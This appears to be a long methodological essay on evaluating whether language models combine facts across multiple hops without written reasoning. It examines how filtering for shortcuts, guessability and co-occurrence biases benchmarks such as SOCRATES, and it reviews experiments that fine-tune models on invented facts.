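They sampled 1,500 questions from a set of 71,569 compiled by Biran and colleagues. That total matches the number of questions left after Biran and colleagues filtered for LLaMA 3 8B, so they probably started from that filtered set. They then applied three controls to each model:

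- They kept only questions for which the model got both single-hop facts right.
- They removed questions that the model could answer without the head entity or without the first relation.
- They told the model to answer with a single noun phrase and no reasoning.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the right answer. The researchers did not search training text for places where the head and answer entities appear together. They also don't describe checking whether the replies mentioned the bridge, so a model that ignored the instruction and wrote "Lennon, so Yoko Ono" might have passed.

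For these reasons, the result is easier to interpret as a comparison with written reasoning than as a measure of how well models combine facts. Models did better when they wrote out their steps, and the gap may have been narrowing as models grew. But one common question type asks for the head of state of a person's country of citizenship. Text about a politician or an athlete often mentions the head of state, so a larger model could improve by memorising more of these associations. The bridge in these questions is also a country, which was the easy case in SOCRATES.

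### Models of 2025 and 2026

The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024, so they don't establish what current models can do. Several later studies test whether newer models can combine real facts over two or more hops, but none of those below uses all of the SOCRATES filters. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of up to six facts from Wikidata. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on four-hop questions that mix facts with arithmetic. The table compares their controls with those in SOCRATES and in Greenblatt's study of two to four hops.

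| Study | Are the single facts known? | Associations between head and answer | Guessable answers | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES | Checked for every question | No direct relation, and a search of training text | Ablated prompts and a check for clues in names | Replies that name the bridge first don't count |
| Greenblatt | Checked for one model, as an average | Unusual pairings of facts | Many possible answers for each type of question | Answer must come immediately |
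| Detkov and colleagues | Checked for every chain | No direct link in Wikidata | No entity appears in the name of an earlier one | Reasoning switched off |
| Gu and colleagues | Tested separately for each step | No filter described | Four options, no filter described | Prompt for a direct answer |

The studies' controls differ so much that a higher score in one doesn't show that its models combine facts better. Comparisons within a study are more useful.

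### Three hops and four

Greenblatt designed his questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases that practically name an entity. For example, "17th US president" appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that finding Johnson hardly counts as a separate hop. He did not remove questions that relied on facts a particular model lacked, so older models may have scored lower partly because they lacked those facts. The prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 included filler after the question.

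| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The improvement since GPT-4 is too large to dismiss, even allowing for the filler and some missing knowledge. It has not been steady, though, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

One of the three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. There is no obvious association between Pushkin and goldenrod that would lead the model to the answer.

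Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores. He limited replies to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference. Gemini also scored near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of those correctly when allowed to reason, so Gemini should have scored much higher if it had been using hidden reasoning.

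Gemini's accuracy falls more abruptly at four hops than a constant success rate would predict. A two-hop question requires the model to use one intermediate result, and a three-hop question requires two. If Gemini used each intermediate result correctly 60% of the time, independently, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly (0.6 × 0.6), which is close to the 34% it scored. It would also answer about 22% of four-hop questions correctly (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but it scored at or near chance.

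The calculation is only approximate because the four-hop questions involve partly different facts. One plausible reason for the sudden drop is that the model has a fixed number of layers, and each hop has to happen in a later layer than the one before. Another of Greenblatt's tests fits this explanation. Models did better at adding up N separate facts, which can be recalled in any order, than at following a chain of N hops. With six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time. So the number of facts seems to matter less than having to use each one to find the next.

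### Chains of up to six facts

Detkov and colleagues built chains from 30 relations that lead to a single answer, such as a film's director, a company's founder or a person's father. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two entities that were not neighbours in it. For each model, they kept only the chains in which it knew every fact. Their results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families were:

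- at two hops, 37% to 64% of chains right;
- from four hops on, at most 12%;
- at six hops, 2% to 6%.

The decline is again steeper than a constant success rate would give. At a constant rate, a model that got 64% of two-hop chains right would be expected to get 26% of four-hop chains right. More obscure facts are unlikely to explain the worse results on longer chains. The knowledge filter keeps a six-hop chain only if the model knows all six facts, so longer chains should involve more famous entities.

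The filter also leaves fewer long chains. The test started with 200 chains of each length. If a model had an independent 90% chance of knowing each fact, about 162 two-hop chains would remain but only about 106 six-hop chains. A score of 2% to 6% on the six-hop chains would then mean two to six right answers, some of which could be guesses.

Some of the correct two-hop answers probably come from shortcuts. Suppose a question asks for the father of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata would not normally link a film directly to its director's father, so the question could pass the Wikidata filter. But long biographies of Steven Spielberg mention both *Jaws* and his father, Arnold. A filter that searched the training text would find the two names together and remove the question.

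### Four-hop questions with answers to choose from

Omanic reports much higher scores on multiple-choice questions with four options, where random guessing would score 25%. Without a prompt for written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 49% of the four-hop questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55%. With such a prompt, they reached 71% and 73%. When the models had to write their own answers without the prompt, only 23% and 21% of their replies exactly matched the correct answer.

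The answer options can also make some of the hops unnecessary. One question asks which political party in the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people (35). The full chain goes from *Candida* to Bernard Shaw, then to Ireland, and then to Fine Gael, the party founded in 1933. But all four options are Irish parties, so a model can ignore the play and its author.

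The prompt may not have stopped the models from writing out steps either. The direct replies seem to have run to more than 100 tokens, far more than a model needs to choose between four options. These scores are therefore poor evidence that recent models can combine four facts internally, and they don't contradict Greenblatt's finding that models were near chance on four hops.

Across the models, accuracy with direct prompts was only about 60% on questions where the model had answered all four steps correctly when asked separately. Prompting for written reasoning helped most on these questions, raising accuracy by 21.9 percentage points. It did not raise accuracy when the model had answered three of the four steps wrong. This fits the SOCRATES result, in that written reasoning mainly helps a model use facts it already knows.

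### When the prompt supplies the facts

Models can follow longer chains when they don't have to recall the facts. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that leading models can reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning. The task's name, N-Hop Lookup, suggests that the prompt contains the data.

To test the difference directly, Detkov and colleagues put the facts of each chain in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. Every model got all the two-hop chains right and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek and Nemotron were down to chance by six.

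With real names in the prompt, accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%. The models could now use their memory as well as the prompt, but a model that can't follow the chain could also choose whichever of the 17 possible answers seems to go with the head entity, perhaps because both belong to the same country or period. The invented names prevent this, so they better measure whether a model can follow the chain.

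The number of hops is also only a rough measure of difficulty. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. The same models made no mistakes on two-hop chains of facts given in the prompt. In those chains, each relation specifies which connection to follow. In the network, the model has to look through several neighbours and rule out any point that is also directly connected to the start.

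## How does filtering bias the questions that remain?

Removing questions that a model could answer by a shortcut also changes the mix of questions that remain. Suppose researchers drop a question about John Lennon because the model could have guessed the answer. A correct answer would not have shown that the model combined facts, but the question was also about a very famous musician. If researchers drop many questions like this, most of those left will be about obscure people. A model may be worse at combining facts about obscure people, so its score can fall even if it was not guessing on the dropped questions. This shift toward obscure people is selection bias, a difference that the filter creates between the remaining questions and the ones they should represent.

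Filtering could cause a large drop in performance, even a threefold one, when models used no shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, cites the roughly threefold drop after the removal of shortcuts and concludes that much of the perceived reasoning is "illusory". That would follow if the whole drop came from invalid successes, but the size of the drop doesn't establish this.

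In an invented example, a model never guesses, and it combines facts correctly in 30% of questions about famous head entities and 6% of questions about obscure ones. If three quarters of the unfiltered questions are about famous entities, the model scores 24%. If filtering leaves only one question in twelve about a famous entity, it scores 8%.

The real drop almost certainly includes many invalid successes, since models do guess and do memorise associations.

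### What the filters left in SOCRATES

SOCRATES began with roughly 100,000 candidate questions. That number fell to about 32,000 and then to the final 7,232, about 7% of the candidates. Not all of the others were removed for having shortcuts. Some failed other checks, and Yang and colleagues kept only a sample of the questions with a year as the bridge.

Even so, years dominate what is left:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share |
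|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% |
| City or university | 91 | 1.3% |

The co-occurrence filter probably explains part of this imbalance, because text about a person or university often mentions things associated with that person's or university's country. The filter for clues in names applies only when the bridge is a country, so it can remove only country questions. There were probably also many more year questions before filtering, because researchers can combine every person's birth year with every annual prize or tournament.

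This mix largely determines the overall score. GPT-4o combined facts in 84.5% of the country questions that qualified for it and 5.7% of the year questions. If w is the share of country questions, and the few questions about cities and universities are left out, then

overall score = w × 84.5% + (1 − w) × 5.7%.

The same calculation works for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 82.6% on countries and 6.7% on years.

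| Share of country questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| As published (about 2%) | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| 75% | 64.8% | 63.6% |

When the two groups are weighted equally, GPT-4o scores 45.1% instead of 7.6% with the same answers. The ranking of the models also depends on the mix of questions. Claude leads when few questions are about countries, because it did slightly better on years, and GPT-4o leads once countries make up more than about 35%.

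GPT-4o's overall score is 7.6% on questions drawn at random from SOCRATES, and 45.1% if countries and years are given equal weight. Without down-sampling, the overall score would have been even closer to the 5.7% for years. Neither figure is the natural rate at which GPT-4o combines facts, because the candidates for SOCRATES came from a database rather than a natural population of two-hop questions, such as all the ones that users ask.

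This also makes it hard to measure progress by comparing test sets. Detkov and colleagues found that three newer models combined facts in 37% to 64% of two-hop questions. GPT-4o would have scored in the same range on SOCRATES if between 40% and 74% of the questions had been about countries. The newer models may well be better, but we can't work out how much better from the difference between 7.6% and 64%.

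### A worked example with guessable questions

Removing guessable questions can itself introduce bias. Suppose a model has learned both facts needed for each of 1,000 questions and combines them correctly in 30% of the questions. Suppose also that it could guess the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions without the head entity. For simplicity, assume researchers could see how the model reached each answer.

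| Questions | Combined the facts | Guessed correctly | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guessable | 240 | 0 | 560 | 800 |
| Guessable | 60 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 300 | 100 | 600 | 1,000 |

The score depends on what the researchers do with the guessable questions:

- If they keep them all, the model gets 400 of 1,000 right, or 40%.
- If they remove them all, it gets 240 of 800 right, or 30%.
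- If they remove only the ones it answered correctly, it gets 240 of 840 right, or 28.6%.

The first score is too high because it counts the 100 guesses. The second is correct. The third is too low because it drops all 160 right answers in the guessable group but keeps the 40 wrong ones. SOCRATES filters this way, while Biran and colleagues remove all guessable questions.

The 40 wrong answers should not count toward the success rate, even though the model knew both facts in those cases and still failed. A failure is useful in a success rate only if a comparable success could also have counted, and the model would have received no credit for combining the facts in any of those 200 questions.

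The size of this bias depends on how many guessable questions the model gets wrong. If it combines facts in a share p of the N questions that are not guessable, and gets W guessable questions wrong, then

measured score = p × N ÷ (N + W).

In the example, this lowers the score by about 5% in relative terms. If the model had got 100 guessable questions wrong instead of 40, the score would have been 240 ÷ 900, or 26.7%. A model can get such a question wrong because the head entity misleads it. For example, it might name Einstein when asked only for a winner of the physics prize, but someone else once the question mentions Turid Balke.

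Now suppose the model combines facts more often in the guessable questions. This is plausible, because the fame that makes Einstein easy to guess may also make it easier for the model to use the fact that he won the 1921 prize. Say it combines facts in 60% of the guessable questions, guesses 40 more correctly, and gets the other 40 wrong.

| Questions | Combined the facts | Guessed correctly | Wrong | Total |
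|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guessable | 240 | 0 | 560 | 800 |
| Guessable | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 360 | 40 | 600 | 1,000 |

The model now combines facts in 36% of all questions. But it still gets 160 guessable questions right and 40 wrong, so the three scores are still 40%, 30% and 28.6%. Researchers who saw only the answers could not tell this case from the previous one. Removing all the guessable questions now gives 30%, which is too low for the full set but still correct for the questions that are not guessable.

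The researchers can still calculate limits on the true rate for the full set. If the model guessed all 160 right answers in the guessable group, it combined facts in 240 of the 1,000 questions. If it guessed none of them, it combined facts in 400. The true rate is therefore between 24% and 40%, provided that the researchers found every guessable question with the ablated prompts. Reporting only 30% would overstate how certain the result is.

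### Which facts survive each filter

The knowledge filter keeps a larger share of questions about popular facts, and this effect grows with the number of hops. Suppose a model knows 95% of facts about famous entities and 40% of facts about obscure ones, and that knowing one fact is independent of knowing another. If researchers start with 1,000 two-hop questions of each kind, about 903 questions about famous entities would pass the filter (0.95 × 0.95), but only 160 about obscure ones (0.4 × 0.4). Questions about famous entities would then make up 85% of the sample instead of half.

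With six hops, about 735 famous chains would remain and only four obscure ones. If better-known facts are also easier to combine, accuracy on a fixed mix of facts would fall even faster with each hop than the scores Detkov and colleagues report.

The co-occurrence filter pulls in the opposite direction because famous entities appear in so many documents. Suppose an answer appears in a share f of all documents, a head entity appears in n documents, and the two are unrelated. The chance that no document contains both is

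(1 − f)ⁿ.

If the answer appears in one in every 100,000 documents, a person mentioned in 1,000 documents has a 99% chance of passing the filter. Someone mentioned in 100,000 documents has a 37% chance, and someone mentioned in a million has almost none. Accidental matches alone would remove most famous people, and real associations make their odds worse.

Together, these filters favour head entities that are famous enough for the model to recall one fact about them, but obscure enough that few documents mention them. Turid Balke fits this description much better than Scarlett Johansson. A model may give Balke's birth year when asked directly but recall it less reliably in the middle of a longer question. In that case, the score would fall after filtering even if the model had never used a memorised association. Researchers could test this by asking for each fact several times and checking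 whether the model fails most often on questions that rely on the facts it recalls least reliably.

The filter for clues in names probably leaves a disproportionate number of people who, like Natalie Portman, were born abroad or have parents from another country. Their names and life stories often suggest the wrong country, which makes a wrong answer more likely. GPT-4o's 84.5% on countries may therefore understate how often it combines facts about more typical people. But for those people, researchers would have trouble telling whether it had combined the facts or guessed the country from the name.

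The effects of these filters don't predictably cancel out. A knowledge filter might leave too many famous countries as bridges while a co-occurrence filter leaves too many obscure universities as head entities. Checking the average fame of all the entities could then miss both changes.

### How wider knowledge can hide gains from scale

When each model is tested only on questions whose facts it knows, a larger model can be better on every kind of question and still score lower overall. Suppose there are 100 easy questions and 200 hard ones. A small model that knows the facts for all the easy questions but only ten of the hard ones is tested on 110 questions, most of them easy. A large model that knows the facts for all of them is tested on all 300, most of them hard.

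| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Hard questions | 1 of 10 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All questions with known facts | 51 of 110 (46%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

The large model is 10 percentage points better on both the easy and the hard questions, but its overall score is 13 points lower because it knows the facts for many more hard questions. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.

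Using only shared questions removes the reversal. If the large model gets two of the ten shared hard questions right, it scores 62 out of 110, or 56%, compared with 46% for the small model. However, 100 of those 110 questions are easy, so if scaling up mainly helped with hard questions, the overall scores would show little of the gain. If the large model instead got 52% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, it would lead by 30 points on the hard questions but by only about five points on the shared set (56 right answers against 51).

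The weakest model in a comparison has the most influence over the shared set. If researchers added a third model that knew the facts for just 40 easy questions, they could compare all three on at most those 40. The larger model can also lose questions to the guessing filter because of its wide knowledge. A model that knows more famous names may be able to guess more answers, and any question that one model can guess is removed from the shared set for all of them.

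For these reasons, the modest lead of GPT-4o over GPT-4o mini on SOCRATES is only weak evidence that scale helps little. It would help to also report the share of all questions that each model answers correctly, as long as the guessable ones are removed for both. In the first example, that share is 17% for the small model (51 of 300) and 33% for the large one. This share depends on both knowledge and the ability to combine facts, so it shouldn't replace the filtered scores.

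The choice of facts has changed a comparison between real models too. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4 by 29 percentage points on the full set of questions, but by only one point on a smaller set about better-known facts. The smaller set kept only questions about chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union, so it had none about award winners. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling facts about award winners. If so, much of its lead on the full set came from its knowledge of one subject.

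### When successes and failures pass different checks

Filtering can also make two groups from the same test hard to compare. Biran and colleagues compared two-hop questions that the model failed with ones it answered correctly. They required the model to pass both single-hop checks for the failures, but only the first for the successes. The successes might therefore include a case where the model names Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", but fails to name Ono when asked directly for Lennon's spouse.

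A model that gets the two-hop question right but the second fact wrong might have recalled the fact inconsistently, or it might have used a shortcut that the ablated prompts missed. Either way, the success group can contain cases that the failure group excludes by design.

A success rate calculated from such groups could be too high. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions correctly and knows the first fact in all of them, but knows the second fact in only 70. It also fails 330 questions for which it knows both facts. With the unequal checks, it appears to succeed in 100 of 430 cases, or 23%. With both checks applied to both groups, it succeeds in 70 of 400, or 17.5%.

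The sampling makes such a calculation even less meaningful. Biran and colleagues took up to 100 successes and 50 failures for each type of bridge entity. This gave 388 successes and 351 failures for LLaMA 2 7B, and 656 and 595 for LLaMA 3 70B. Successes make up 52% to 53% of the total for both models, although LLaMA 3 70B has ten times as many parameters. A bridge type with 1,000 successes and 10,000 failures would contribute 100 and 50, so a true success rate of 9% would appear as 67%.

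The researchers did not present these numbers as success rates. The limits prevent one common bridge type from dominating, but the mix of bridge types can still differ between the groups. Suppose a model has many successes and failures with city bridges, but only five successes with album bridges. Cities would supply 100 successes and 50 failures, while albums would supply five successes and 50 failures. A difference in internal states might then come from how the model represents cities and albums, not from whether it combined the facts. Applying both knowledge checks to both groups and comparing the groups within each bridge type would largely solve this.

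### Filters that use a model's own answers

Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to make older tests harder. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied tests whose easy questions had been removed with the help of a language model, which they call the adversary.

Researchers adapted an algorithm called AFLite, which uses a model, called the adversary, to turn each question into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a separate training set and removes any test question that enough of them answer correctly. It repeats this on the remaining questions until few easy ones are left. The researchers applied it to four datasets with 18 different adversaries, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

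Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for chance. But three side effects made the new scores hard to interpret.

- The ranking of the models depended on the adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because after strong filtering on MNLI and a similar dataset, the models' scores lay between about 35% and 45%. A few answers could therefore move a model several places.
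- Models did especially badly when they served as their own adversary. Nearly all of them fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose.
- The remaining questions were more often ones that people disagreed about. Such questions may be hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and the score can't distinguish these possibilities.

Using a model to filter a test set penalizes that model relative to others. As an extreme case, suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 40 that both get right. If researchers remove the 60 that A got right, 40 questions remain, of which B got 20 right. A now scores 0% and B scores 50%, although both scored 60% before filtering.

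Filters for implicit reasoning are less drastic than removing every question a model gets right. Filtering with ablated prompts removes only the questions a model can answer with part of the question missing, and the co-occurrence filter doesn't use the model's answers at all. But ablated prompts still make the test set depend on the model being tested, so a model that guesses well has more questions removed.

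The filter for clues in names might also affect some companies' models more than others. Yang and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which come from the same developers as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If models from one developer tend to know the same facts, the filter may remove more of the questions that those two larger models would find easy. Phang and colleagues tested much smaller models on different tasks, so their results don't show that this happened. Any effect on the overall SOCRATES score should be tiny because few of its questions have a country as the bridge, but it could matter when comparing scores on those questions.

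To reduce the problem, Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the adversaries to measure how hard the new test is. They also suggest combining several different adversaries, which might spread the penalty more evenly, but they note that this would take much more computation and still leave too many disputed questions.

### How researchers can limit the bias

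The easiest remedy is to publish the number of questions left after each stage, separately for each relation and each type of bridge. For SOCRATES, this would show how much of the dominance of years was there at the start and how much the filters added. These counts can mislead, though, because they depend on the order of the filters. Suppose the co-occurrence filter would remove 400 of 1,000 questions by itself, the ablated-prompt filter would remove 200, and 150 of these are the same questions. If the co-occurrence filter goes first, the ablated-prompt filter removes only 50 more. If the ablated-prompt filter goes first, the co-occurrence filter removes only 250. Researchers should therefore also report what each filter removes by itself and how much the filters overlap.

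Scores should come with the same breakdown, as they do for bridge types in SOCRATES. A finer breakdown could separate anthems from capitals, or the Masters Tournament from Nobel Prizes. But small groups give unreliable scores, and with only 166 country questions, some relations would have very few.

It seems best to remove guessable questions whether or not the model gets the full question right. This avoids the downward bias in the worked example and takes little extra work, because researchers can run the ablated prompts on every question. The same rule is harder to apply when a model lists several answers or writes out the bridge, because the model might write out its steps only when it can recall them. Researchers could instead rerun those questions with a stricter prompt, or report the score both with those replies counted as wrong and with all of them removed.

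Reweighting makes some questions count more so that the sample matches a chosen population. The equal weights that gave GPT-4o 45.1% are a simple example. If a filter keeps 10% of the questions in one group and 50% in another, researchers can recover the original mix by giving each remaining question in the first group five times the weight of each one in the second. They should remove invalid questions first, since a guessed answer isn't evidence of reasoning, however it is weighted.

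Reweighting also has a more basic limit, because it can't restore a group that has disappeared from the sample. If the co-occurrence filter removes every question about very famous people, no choice of weights will show how well the model combines facts about them. Even when a group survives, its remaining questions may be untypical. For example, giving more weight to the remaining country questions also gives more weight to people whose names don't suggest where they were born.

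Large weights also increase the uncertainty. From the published scores, about 140 country questions and 5,600 year questions seem to have qualified for GPT-4o. If the two groups had equal weight, each country question would count as much as 40 year questions. Assuming the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about three percentage points either side of the equal-weight score of 45.1%, compared with 0.7 points either side of the 7.6% score on the published mix. GPT-4o's 0.4-point lead over Claude with equal weights would therefore be too small to be meaningful. Claude's 0.8-point lead on the published mix is also within the range of chance, by a rough calculation that treats the two models' sets of questions as separate.

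These intervals are probably too narrow, because many questions share a fact. SOCRATES has 931 questions about the Masters, which had fewer than 90 winners to ask about, so on average more than ten questions depend on the same tournament. If a model can't use the fact that Jack Nicklaus won in 1975, it may fail every question about people born that year. When groups of m questions have correlated results, the variance of the score grows by a factor of roughly

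1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same group. With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. Researchers can allow for this by treating all the questions that share a fact as one unit when they estimate the uncertainty.

Researchers can also rerun the analysis with stricter and looser filters. They might allow no co-occurrences, then up to ten, or require the model to recall each fact once, then in most of several attempts. If the score barely changes, the exact thresholds matter little. If loosening the co-occurrence filter raises the score from, say, 8% to 20%, the added questions either contain shortcuts or are easier for legitimate reasons.

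A matched comparison would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could pair each question that the co-occurrence filter removes with one that it keeps, matching the relations and the approximate number of documents that mention the head entity. If the model answers 50% of the removed questions correctly and 35% of their matches, shortcuts could account for about 15 percentage points. The matches will never be perfect, and the most famous entities may have none, but this comparison would be better evidence than the full drop from unfiltered to filtered scores.

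The last option is to write questions that need less filtering and give every model the same ones, as Greenblatt did in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. As a check on guessing, he points to Claude Haiku 3.5, which is presumably decent at guessing but scored very low on two-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the whole test correctly when allowed to reason, so few questions can be faulty or too obscure for it.

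This approach still selects some facts over others. For example, Greenblatt left out the birthdays of Miss America winners because models had not consistently memorised them, and he acknowledges that his questions are not very diverse. But he made most of these choices when designing the templates, so they don't depend on whether a particular model got a question right. The main drawback is that the results may apply only to a narrow range of facts, such as atomic numbers, ages at death and award winners.

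## Can invented facts replace filtering?

With real facts, researchers have to work out afterwards what a model might have read. They can avoid much of that work by inventing the facts and training a model on them. In one example, an invented character called Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. The model can learn these facts only from the documents that the researchers wrote. If none of those documents mentions Russ and Showing together, the model cannot have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

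Invented facts, usually called synthetic facts, have other advantages. Researchers can assign spouses and cities at random, so that names give no clue to the answer. Nobody in the data is famous, so researchers don't need to remove famous people, which is one way that filters bias a sample of real questions. Every model can also learn the same facts, which makes models easier to compare.

The drawback of invented facts is that the model learns them in an unusual way. Some researchers fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a small set of new text. Others train a small model from scratch on only invented facts. In both cases, a failure to combine the facts may come from the training rather than from a general limit of language models.

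### Two invented facts

The chain from Russ to Showing comes from Balesni and colleagues, who fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They wrote 30 versions of every question so that the models would learn the facts and not just one sentence. Each of the 693 chains supplied two single-hop questions. The 450 practice chains also supplied a two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. That makes 68,580 training examples:

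(693 × 2 + 450 × 2) × 30 = 68,580.

All four models recalled the single facts. On two-hop questions about the other 243 chains, they did well with written steps but scored no better than chance without them.

The answer format didn't cause this result, at least for the two open models, because the researchers allowed them to answer only with cities from the test set. They also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If a model had begun to favour the correct city without ranking it first, its loss would have fallen even though its accuracy stayed the same. But throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was nearly identical to the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so the models had made no measurable progress towards combining the facts.

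The practice questions don't seem to have helped either. When the researchers trained Llama without the written-step examples, or without any two-hop examples, its direct answers stayed at chance. But removing the written-step examples made it much worse at answering with written steps.

### Attempts to make the models combine the facts

One possible explanation is that the models stored the facts in the wrong order. For example, if training had stored Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20, the model would identify Hay too late to look up her birthplace.

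Storage order can't be the whole explanation. If training placed facts at random depths, about half of the chains would have their facts in the right order by luck, and the models should have scored around 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tested the idea. They trained Llama on the first facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts while updating only layers 12 to 24, then on two-hop questions while updating all layers, and repeated the whole cycle once. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so the experiment didn't perfectly isolate the effect of storage order.

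The researchers then tried to teach the first hop directly. They added a training target that rewarded Llama for representing Hay internally by the end of the phrase that describes her. In one version, the hidden state had to predict the name "Hay" through the logit lens. In the other, it had to resemble the vector the model uses when it reads that name.

The model met this target almost perfectly on the practice chains, but it did not learn to represent the spouse in new questions. It had apparently memorised the name for each practice question instead of learning to look up the spouse. The target also rewarded the model only for finding Hay, not for using her to find Showing. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a better target might reward both, but it would be much harder to compute.

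### Facts that appear together

The same researchers had more success when they put both facts in the same training document. They wrote that Russ had married Hay in one sentence and where Hay was born in the next. Llama then answered some of the new two-hop questions correctly without written steps.

This result is hard to interpret because the document also puts Russ next to Showing. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the model could learn to associate the two without using Hay. Researchers try to filter the same kind of co-occurrence out of tests on real facts.

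They also tried separating the two facts with other text. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Accuracy fell when the document also covered three other couples and dropped to chance with ten, although the loss was still better than chance.

Association could explain even the result with three other couples. A model that had learned only which four cities shared a document with Russ could pick one of them at random and be right 25% of the time, well above chance for the whole set of cities. A better test would compare how often the model names the right city, Showing, with how often it names each of the other three. If it named Showing far more often, that would show it had learned more than which names appeared together.

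Llama could also answer when the prompt contained both facts along with ten other chains in random order. It had no training on these facts, so it can't have learned an association between them, but it also didn't have to recall them.

### One invented fact and one real one

The most informative of these experiments combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model had already learned from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers could then ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. No text written before the experiment could have answered that question.

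They made 17 datasets like this, with about 20 invented facts each, and trained a separate model on each one. They asked 63 types of two-hop question in all. Unlike in the experiment with Russ and Hay, the training data included no two-hop questions.

| Question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented first fact | Nadia's favourite language | Over 99% |
| Real second fact | Creator of Scala | About 65% |
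| Both, without written steps | Creator of Nadia's favourite language | About 20% |

The models could recall both facts in roughly 64% of cases (0.99 × 0.65), if recalling one is independent of recalling the other. If all the correct two-hop answers came from those cases, the models combined the facts in about 31% of them (20 ÷ 64). This estimate is rough because accuracy varied a lot between types of question and some correct answers could be lucky guesses.

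Balesni and colleagues conclude that the models must have combined facts, because shortcuts could not produce a score above chance. That seems right for most of the data but slightly too strong. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model might guess Finland from her surname, which is the kind of clue that the SOCRATES filters remove, but the surname would not help it guess her favourite programming language.

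The result also rules out two explanations for the failure with Russ and Hay. Llama 3 8B failed in that test too, so the cause can't be that the model is unable to combine facts it learned separately. The cause also can't be that fine-tuned facts are useless for reasoning, since Nadia's favourite language was a fine-tuned fact. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference.

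They suggest that the problem may be how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce Hay's name from "Russ is married to Hay", and learns what to do when it reads her name from "Hay was born in Showing". To answer the two-hop question, it has to use the result of the first lookup to start the second, but the internal form that is good for producing a name may be poor for looking up a fact about that person. Writing "Hay" avoids this problem because the model can then read the name like any other word.

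Scala might avoid the problem because it appeared in many contexts in the model's original training, sometimes as an answer and sometimes as a subject. But the fact about Scala's creator is also real, so the two experiments differ in more than the familiarity of the bridge. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach a model an invented fact about a real bridge, such as a made-up mascot for Scala, and ask for the mascot of Nadia's favourite language. The model should succeed if a familiar bridge is enough, and fail if the second fact must come from the original training.

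### What the original training might add

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, offer an explanation of why models can infer other facts from a newly learned one. They taught models facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and found that the models could identify the language people speak in John Doe's city.

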